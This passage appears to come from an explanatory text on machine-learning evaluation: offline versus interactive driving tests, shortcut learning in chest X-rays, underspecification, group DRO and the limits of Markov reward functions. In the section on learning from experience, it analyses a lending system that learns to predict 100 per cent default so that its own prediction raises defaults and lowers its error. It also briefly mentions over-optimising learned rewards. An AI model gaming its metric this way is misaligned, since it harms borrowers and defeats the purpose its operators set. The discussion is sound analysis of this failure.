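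Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared models' prediction error on recorded drives with how well the models drove. They recorded 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in a simulated town, trained a varied set of models to predict its steering, and sent each model on 25 trips among simulated cars and pedestrians. Prediction error was only weakly correlated with driving quality. Two models with the same error could drive very differently, and a model with a very low error could drive terribly.

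Codevilla and colleagues give the timing of the errors as one reason. Suppose two models' direction of travel is always off by one degree, so their average errors on a recording are identical. One errs alternately to the left and right, and its car wobbles slightly but stays in its lane. The other always errs to the left, so its car is 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres.

Errors on recorded images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the side predicted driving quality better than errors on the forward view alone, perhaps because such images resemble what a car sees after it has veered. Codevilla and colleagues also found error measures that correlated with driving quality more than 60 per cent more strongly than squared error did.

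*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) repeats the comparison for eight newer methods, using their published results on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, and Bench2Drive, an interactive one. The traditional measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the Bench2Drive score. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, because a lower distance is better. The paper calls the two uncorrelated, but with only eight methods the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.5.

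NAVSIM's own score, which covers safety and progress along the route, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision part had only 0.45, because nearly every method now does too well on it for it to separate them. Even the full score ranked some methods in the wrong order.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several structural reasons why recorded and interactive tests disagree. A recorded test uses situations the expert got into, not ones the model would have got into itself, and other road users don't react to the model. These are gaps in the data. The traditional measures also penalise a model for passing a parked van later than the expert did, even if both choices are safe, which is a fault in the objective. Interactive tests have weaknesses too, because their results depend on details of the simulator and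 the car's controls. The paper therefore recommends using both kinds of test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats recorded scores as auxiliary indicators, because they can't measure how well a model recovers from its own errors.

### Simulated people as training partners

An interactive simulator needs simulated people who react to the system, and developers usually judge them by how closely they resemble real people. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most realistic simulated people are also the best for training robots. They built eight models of drivers, most of them fitted to recordings from German motorways, and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained policies by reinforcement learning against each model, with three runs per model, then tested every policy against a second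 set of models fitted to different recordings.

No measure of realism reliably identified the best training partner. On the motorway, a simple neural network came closest to real drivers in speed, acceleration and distances. It had a crash rate of 63 per cent in simulation, but policies trained against it had the best average performance or were within rounding of the best. In the handover task, the model closest to real people by the same kind of measure was the worst of the six training partners. Some measures also gave different results depending on how the researchers encoded the movements.

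Training a policy among the same kind of drivers it would meet in the test wasn't always best. In tests where the other cars followed a standard traffic formula called IDM, a policy trained among IDM cars earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other driver models earned more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that erratic drivers give a policy useful practice with dangerous situations. But the dangerous behaviour must have some pattern to it, because policies trained among cars that accelerated at random did poorly.

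The test may have favoured these policies. No real people took part, and each policy's overall score was its average across all the simulated drivers, several of which crash far more often than real drivers do. A policy that had practised among recklessly driven cars was therefore well prepared for the test, and might have a smaller advantage on a real motorway.

### Learning from experience

In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. In their view, human data can take a system roughly as far as people have already got, and good human data is running out in important fields. The data a system gathers from its own experience keeps growing, and gets better as the system improves. They also wanted rewards to come from measured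 consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer before anyone has acted on it.

This addresses much of the data gap, because the training cases come from the system's own use. A kart that falls off the track gets practice near the edge, and a system that overrates an action can try it and discover the error. Some gaps remain. A hospital can't send pneumonia patients home to see which ones die, a lender still sees repayments only from the people it lends to, and a robot that trains in a simulator practises with simulated people rather than real ones.

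Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to reward. Suppose that in a riskier group of borrowers the default rate is 30 per cent plus half the predicted rate, and that the bank rewards its system for a low squared error. Ordinary retraining ends with a prediction of 60 per cent, which comes true, and an average squared error of 0.24. A system that tried different predictions and learned from the results would learn to predict 100 per cent. The interest rate set on that prediction would raise the default rate to 80 per cent, but the average squared error would fall to 0.20. A third more borrowers would default than under ordinary retraining, even though the system's data perfectly represented the conditions in which it was used.

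Measuring consequences doesn't prevent this, because a loan default is a measured consequence just as a heart rate is. Silver and Sutton suggested that user feedback could guide which measurements a system pursues. The feedback then determines the reward, and systems can also over-optimise a reward learned from human judgements. The bank would still have to decide how much a borrower's default should count against a gain in accuracy.

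## How well trained models generalise to new conditions

A model can pass its held-out test and then fail in use, even if it doesn't affect the cases it receives. The test uses only cases from the training distribution P, so two models that agree on those cases get the same score even if they give opposite answers on cases that occur only in use. Training can't distinguish between them either, because it uses the same kind of records.

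### Shortcuts

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a model sorts objects into two classes by shape and colour. A model that uses only shape is right about 85 per cent of the time under all conditions. Colour agrees with the class in 98 per cent of training cases but only 2 per cent of cases in a later test. Ordinary training produces a model that is almost always right in training but right only 14 per cent of the time in the later test.

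The link with colour in this example is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the records but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. The training algorithm worked correctly, since colour was the better predictor in the records.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut in models that read chest X-rays, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

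The higher figure is largely due to the difference between the two hospitals. On Mount Sinai's held-out X-rays alone, the network's AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's it was 0.733. The AUC depends on how a model ranks pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and in about 73 per cent of the pairs in the combined test, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient, without using the image, had an AUC of 0.861.

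The network could easily have learned this rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were one clue, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

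| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The uneven data made the model score much higher at the hospitals it was trained on but did not improve its score in Indiana. It is less certain that the uneven data made the model worse there, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error for the Indiana scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. Pooling data from the hospitals may even have helped. The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for a model trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at the NIH, though these margins overlap too.

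The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8), so a model could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

Removing a known shortcut may not stop a model from relying on another. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes models that seemed to predict people's diets from knee X-rays. When the researchers prevented a model from learning one misleading cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

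### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

In these examples the shortcut improved the score on the original data, but sometimes a shortcut scores no better than the alternative. Suppose shape and colour both identified the class perfectly in training. A model that used shape and one that used colour would both have an error rate of zero, and training might produce either, depending on the random initial parameters.

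In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. In the domain-adaptation bound, λ may be small because some model works in both settings, but the training records aren't enough to identify it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if the data favour a shortcut, identically trained models should have the same defects, whereas underspecification should make them fail in different ways.

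"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports on 50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifiers' average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict which classifiers would do better on the pixelated ones.

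The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. But a typical pair of the classifiers disagreed on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since the classifiers misclassified about three quarters of the ObjectNet photographs and two classifiers can give different wrong answers to the same photograph.

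D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those pictures doesn't fully explain the difference. They found weaker evidence, which they call exploratory, that the random seed affected a skin-condition model's accuracy on particular skin types.

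Language models behaved similarly. In a test of which person a pronoun refers to, a group of models had accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but they differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. (Similar ambiguity can affect the goals that a system learns, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.)

Underspecification is in one way easier to fix than a shortcut that improves accuracy on the original data. If some of the equally accurate models already behave well in new conditions, a developer who can identify them can choose one without losing accuracy on that data. Identifying them requires additional tests, and someone has to think of the right ones.

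### Accuracy on old and new data

Recht and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on new data under nearly ideal conditions. They collected a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website as the originals and from a similar period, and gave workers on the same crowdsourcing platform the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 per cent.

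The order of the models hardly changed, however, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scores 78.3 per cent on the old photographs should score 66.7 per cent on the new ones, and one such model scored 67.0 per cent. Each extra percentage point on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. If developers had only tuned their models to the old test, later models should have gained less and less on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

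In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely this pattern holds. They included several data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, such as the move to a new hospital or a later year. They plotted accuracies on a stretched scale, where the step from 98 to 99 per cent is longer than the step from 50 to 51, and fitted a line. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy under the new conditions that the line accounts for.

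| Data | What is new in the second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | re-collected photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (WILDS), models first trained on ImageNet | different camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (WILDS), models trained from scratch | different camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

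The domain-adaptation bound allows far more scatter than appears in the first two rows. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images usually moved it along the line instead of off it. So a developer choosing between models can often use the old test, although its score is a poor estimate of accuracy in the new setting.

The line did not always fit well. In Camelyon17, a WILDS data set of tissue slides, models learn to recognise breast cancer and are then tested on slides from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differ. Models that correctly classified about 95 per cent of slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The line also fitted poorly for photographs with certain kinds of artificial noise added.

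These results are compatible with the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between identically trained models. A line fitted to models of very different quality can have an R² close to 1 and still leave some scatter. If the accuracies on new data have a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² of 0.996 leaves a scatter of about 0.6 points around the line. A developer choosing between bad and good models can ignore that. But when all the candidates have the same accuracy on the old data, their accuracies on new data differ only by this scatter, which can be very large on data such as Camelyon17.

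Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several data sets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. In such cases, researchers who select models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on new data, and won't find out that they have. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the label, can be enough to produce this negative correlation.

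#### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some cases falls. Suppose a new hospital has 800 ordinary patients and 200 with an additional condition. Model A is right for 80 per cent of the ordinary patients and 60 per cent of the others, or 76 per cent overall. Model B, which did better on the old data, is right for 90 per cent of the ordinary patients and 40 per cent of the others, or 80 per cent overall. Anyone who compares only the averages will choose Model B, although it is wrong for 40 more of the patients with the additional condition.

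Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an algorithm to search widely used benchmarks for subsets of the new data on which models that were more accurate on the old data do worse. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the new cases. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data. For example, chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

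Searching thousands of cases for exceptions to a pattern is bound to find some. The result is still informative because many of the subsets were large and their members had something recognisable in common, as the pleura patients did.

Good performance after one change in conditions doesn't guarantee good performance after another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on several unfamiliar test sets, after removing the effect of their accuracy on familiar data. The scores could be strongly correlated or negatively correlated, depending on the model and the pair of test sets. Methods for estimating accuracy on new data without labels don't always work either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they failed when the groups in the data came from strong spurious correlations, though they worked much better on other groupings.

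#### Models in biology

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a 2026 opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that biologists place too much trust in benchmark scores. One of their examples is a network trained to identify animals in over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 American studies. It was about 97 per cent accurate on data like its training data, but its accuracy fell as low as 36 per cent on other data sets from the same region.

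The article doesn't report new experiments, and that network dates from 2020. Its examples don't fully support its suggestion that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. They show that a high score can mislead, but not how often, and the lines Miller and colleagues found suggest that benchmark rankings often carry over. The article's practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. It recommends that researchers should state which images a score is based on, and that people should be able to try a model on their own labelled data before using it.

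Randomly chosen test records are also a problem in genetics. *From reference-genome prediction to causal generalization*, a 2026 review of models that predict how plant genes behave, points out that testing a model on random stretches of one reference genome doesn't show how well it will work on other varieties, tissues or growing conditions, where people often want to use it.

### Training for the worst case, or for what stays the same

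Developers can also change the training, for example with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a family of methods that minimise the worst loss over a set of possible distributions instead of the average loss on the training data. In the group version, the developer divides the cases into groups, usually by combining the label with the feature that might serve as a shortcut, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) does. For photographs of cows and camels, the groups could be cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

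A simplified version has two groups. Suppose 95 per cent of the training photographs show an animal against its usual background and 5 per cent against an unusual one. With L₁ and L₂ for the losses in these groups,

ordinary training minimises 0.95 × L₁ + 0.05 × L₂

group DRO minimises the larger of L₁ and L₂

| Model | Error on usual backgrounds | Error on unusual backgrounds | Average error | Worst group's error |
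|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

Ordinary training selects model A, while group DRO selects model B by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Model B's error will stay at or below 10 per cent for any mixture of these two groups, while model A's could rise to 40 per cent. This guarantee doesn't hold if a new kind of background appears or the relation between picture and label changes.

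Validation scores can be seriously unreliable for small groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods and found that scores on the validation set, the records used to choose between versions of a model, considerably overestimated performance on the test set. A minority group could have as few as two validation cases. A model that classifies 60 per cent of such cases correctly has a 36 per cent chance of getting both right, and among ten such models with independent errors, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will get both right.

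The other family of methods, invariant prediction, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The best-known version, invariant risk minimisation (2019), searches for a representation of the inputs for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment.

Suppose that a digit's colour agrees with its label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in another, as in an experiment in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), and that shape gives the right label 75 per cent of the time in both. If the two environments are pooled in equal parts, a rule based on colour is right 85 per cent of the time, so ordinary training favours colour. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with the two environments as its groups also favours colour, because colour's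 worst error is 20 per cent and shape's is 25 per cent. An invariant method keeps shape and rejects colour, because colour's relation to the label differs between the environments. If colour later agrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time, shape is much the better choice. But if colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in both environments, the method would have no basis for rejecting it.

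#### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and compared nine training algorithms on seven data sets that each covered several environments. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues likewise wrote in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) that most existing algorithms did not outperform simple baselines.

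Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the tests are at fault, because a method that avoids shortcuts can only show its advantage on data where the shortcut stops working. If colour still matches the label 80 per cent of the time in the new data, a model that relies on colour does well, and one that relies on shape seems the worse choice. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and proved that the usual strong positive relation between old and new accuracy can't appear under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show that relation, so they don't meet the conditions.

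This weakens the case against the specialised methods, because most of the tests they failed to win were unsuited to them, but it doesn't show that they work. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on three benchmarks with strong spurious correlations, giving them a small number of unlabelled cases from the new setting. Most of the existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own robust method beat ordinary training by 38.9 per cent on photographs of birds, 49.5 per cent on photographs of celebrities and 6.6 per cent on coloured digits. These gains are large, but they were reported by the method's developers.

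A developer also needs to know which kind of shift to expect, and the training records don't contain that information. If the shortcut keeps working, ordinary training is a reasonable choice, and a method that discards the shortcut may lose accuracy without any benefit.

### Can enough data make every case familiar?

Another approach is to collect so much varied data that nothing in use is new. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, who worked on the benchmark studies above, describes a tendency in the field to assume that ordinary training on very large data sets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. He disagrees with it. The argument for the assumption has three premises:

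1. **Coverage:** the training data contain cases like all those the model will meet.
2. **Stability:** the relation between inputs and labels is the same in use as in the training data.
3. **Learning:** the model learns that relation, and not a shortcut that does equally well on the training data.

If all three are true, the model should do about as well on each kind of case in use as it did in training.

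The strongest support for coverage comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, and it lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Several things about CLIP were new, so Alex Fang and colleagues tested them separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), and traced its robustness mainly to the greater variety of its training images. In one test, training on ImageNet photographs with their original captions did not produce CLIP's robustness, so the captions were not the reason.

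Their result supports coverage for pictures of everyday objects, which are abundant on the web. It hardly tests stability, because a sketch of a banana has the same label as a photograph of one. Even a large dataset can lack coverage, as the camera-trap network with its 3 million images shows. The review *Virtual cells* notes that larger collections of single-cell data can likewise repeat existing biases in tissues and laboratory batches without adding information about how cells work.

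ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests systems on interactive puzzles that are meant to be unfamiliar. The puzzles come without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the puzzles. In March, the foundation reported a best score of 0.50 per cent for the leading AI models. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

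The March result counts against coverage, since the leading models had trained on huge amounts of varied data and still failed at almost everything in the test. The September result is harder to interpret because the scores don't distinguish between two explanations. Later models may have trained on more tasks of this kind, which would be a success for coverage. They may also have become better at working out unfamiliar rules during the test, in which case they can cope without coverage. The harness matters too, because Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day on another of the foundation's harnesses, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Neither result tests stability, because nobody changed the meaning of a label between training and use.

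A bigger model and more training data can greatly improve average accuracy under new conditions without ensuring that every version of the model learns the same thing. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of a larger classifier that had first trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Its average accuracy was 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7 per cent for the smaller classifiers, and 52.0 per cent on ObjectNet, compared with 25.9 per cent. But on photographs with altered contrast, the 30 versions' accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about twenty times the figure for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

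More varied training data can weaken shortcuts or create them, depending on whether the new cases break or strengthen the link between shortcut and label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two models that handle both images and text improved on unseen kinds of shortcut after further training on a wider range of shortcuts, but became less accurate on ordinary images. In the X-ray study, adding a second hospital made the data more varied but also made the hospital a clue to the diagnosis.

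More data of the same kind helps least with the premise of stability. That premise is plausible for photographs of objects, but it often fails for records of people, and it also fails when the model itself will change how people act. If every hospital sent asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, records from a thousand more hospitals wouldn't show how those patients would fare at home.

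## Why real objectives are hard to write as one function

Even with perfectly representative data, training only produces a model that does well on its formal objective. In the hiring example, the employer wants decisions that are productive, ethical and legal. Lipton notes that developers typically can't optimise ethics or legality directly. An employer who tries to combine the three aims into one function can fail for at least four reasons.

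There may be no function of the required form. For example, if the employer won't accept any risk of breaking the law, however large the gain in productivity, no weighted sum of legal risk and productivity can express that preference. Or a suitable function may exist but depend on facts that nobody can measure, such as how productive the rejected applicants would have been. The employer may also not be able to state the function in full, because she can't foresee every kind of unfair decision. And managers, applicants and judges may disagree about what a fair decision is. These problems need different remedies, since better measurement won't settle a disagreement about fairness.

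### When one function is enough

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each outcome can represent someone's preferences. Their theory compares lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability. Write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four axioms:

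- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Independence:** A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the lottery pA + (1−p)C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for a temperature scale.

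Real preferences can break these axioms. Someone may have no view on whether justice outweighs mercy, which isn't the same as finding them equally good, and so violate completeness. The employer who refuses all legal risk violates continuity. Let A be a lawful and productive decision, B a lawful but unproductive one, and C an unlawful one. She prefers B to any lottery with a chance of C, however small, but prefers A to B, so no value of p makes her indifferent. (An employer who hires anybody at all takes some legal risk, so few people can really have this preference.)

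The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed a stronger claim, the reward hypothesis. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that an agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues showed that the four axioms guarantee such a reward exists if the reward for each step may depend on everything that happened before. The reward is then the utility of the history with the new step minus the utility without it, and these differences add up to the utility of the whole history.

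Standard reinforcement learning, however, uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B. Then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on A or B. A first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. Someone who would rather have soup than cake, but after a bowl of soup would rather have cake than more soup, violates the axiom with perfectly sensible preferences.

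### Both left or both right

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

For example, suppose a robot fits the top hinge of a door and then the bottom one, each on the left or the right. The door works if both hinges are on the same side. The reward for each step can depend on which hinge the robot is fitting and which side it chooses, so there are four rewards, T_L and T_R for the top hinge and B_L and B_R for the bottom one.

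| Top hinge | Bottom hinge | Door works | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | T_L + B_L |
| right | right | yes | T_R + B_R |
| left | right | no | T_L + B_R |
| right | left | no | T_R + B_L |

The totals for the two working doors add up to T_L + T_R + B_L + B_R, and so do the totals for the two broken ones. If both working doors have the highest possible total, m, the broken doors' totals also add up to 2m. Neither can exceed m, so both equal m, and the broken doors are optimal too. Because the two sums are equal, no choice of rewards can put both working doors above both broken ones. Discounting the second reward doesn't change this, because it multiplies B_L and B_R by the same number.

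The argument extends to longer tasks. Suppose "always left" and "always right" are both optimal and each visits every state. Then left and right must both lead to the best achievable total from every state, and so must any mixture of them.

The designer could stop treating the sides equally and award one point for each hinge on the left. A fully trained robot would then build only working doors. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always does the same thing in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. They don't think this is enough, because training on complex tasks often fails to find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The reward for left hinges doesn't, because it gives one point to a door with one hinge on each side and none to a working door with both hinges on the right.

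Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that, for a given task and known environment, either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no such reward. Such tasks are therefore not rare, though random tasks may differ from the ones people care about.

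Adding memory to the state solves the hinge problem. If the state records where the top hinge went, the designer can give one point for putting the bottom hinge on the same side, so both working doors score 1 and both broken ones score 0. Recording every choice soon becomes impractical, since 20 left-or-right choices have over a million possible histories. But for a robot fitting 20 hinges, the state only needs to record the side of the first one and whether any later hinge went on the other side.

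Reward machines use this idea by keeping a small number of memory states, which change as events occur and determine the current reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including reward machines and logical formulas about the order of events. They argued that none was both easy to optimise with the techniques of the time and able to express most of what the others could.

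### Several aims, limits and risk

Some objectives have several parts, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same way as such an objective only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the parts, a condition that many reasonable objectives don't meet.

Suppose a company has ten strong recruits and wants its weaker department to be as strong as possible. It could send all ten to sales, all ten to engineering, or five to each. With weights w for sales and v for engineering, these plans score 10w, 10v and 5w + 5v. The even split scores the average of the other two, so no weights can make it score higher than both. A reward that depends on how many recruits each department already has can express this aim, so memory helps here too.

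Even with memory, some objectives with a limit are still hard to write as one function. For example, the employer might want the most productive hiring method that leads to an average of at most one upheld discrimination complaint a year.

| Method | Productivity | Complaints a year | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 10 | 2 | no |
| C | 3 | 0 | yes |
| A or C, by coin toss | 4 | 0 | yes |
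| B or C, by coin toss | 6.5 | 1 | yes |

An employer prefers method A to method B because B is over the legal limit. But the limit applies to an average, so if a coin toss gives her method C half the time, she prefers B to A for the other half. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function represents her preferences, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits can break the axioms. A limit on an average may not be what she means by legality, though, since she could hardly defend B in court by saying that she had tossed a coin first.

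Several rewards with limits can nevertheless express tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that, apart from degenerate cases, for any set of deterministic policies there is a reward with several components that can pick out that set. In the hinge example, the designer can add a point for a top hinge on the left and subtract one for a bottom hinge on the left. Both working doors then total 0, and the broken ones total 1 and −1. Requiring a total of at least 0 and at most 0 leaves only the working doors. This works only if the robot never chooses at random, because a robot that built both kinds of broken door equally often would also average 0.

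Aversion to risk also makes the value of a step depend on what came before. A cautious investor might prefer a certain gain of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Maximizing the average square root of the total gives this preference, because √5 is about 2.2 and half of √11 is about 1.7. A gain of 4 then adds 2 to the square root for someone who has nothing, but only about 0.5 for someone who already has 12. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curved function of the original total for every possible sequence of steps. The preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so including the running total in the state solves the problem.

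Some instructions, such as Skalse and Abate's example "always be able to return to the start", are about what a system could do instead of what it does. In a known environment, a developer can list every position from which return is impossible and penalise the system for entering it, but the list changes with the environment. If a robot trains in a simulator where every door opens from both sides, and some doors in the real building lock behind it, this distribution shift makes the reward itself wrong, even though it was correct in the simulator.

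### Facts that nobody can observe

Even an employer with a good objective function can't observe some of the values it needs. She never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, or whether her decision about a woman would have been different if the applicant had been a man.

A reward can depend only on what the developer can get recorded. Economists know a similar limit from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that a contract can't usefully refer to something that neither party can observe, or that both can observe but neither can prove to a court. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of a medical system that might optimise patients' cholesterol without considering whether they will keep taking the treatment. When developers can't record what they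 care about, they use measurable proxies, which can fail in other ways.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Some measures of fairness are easy to calculate, but a model usually can't satisfy all of them. This became clear in a dispute about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups.

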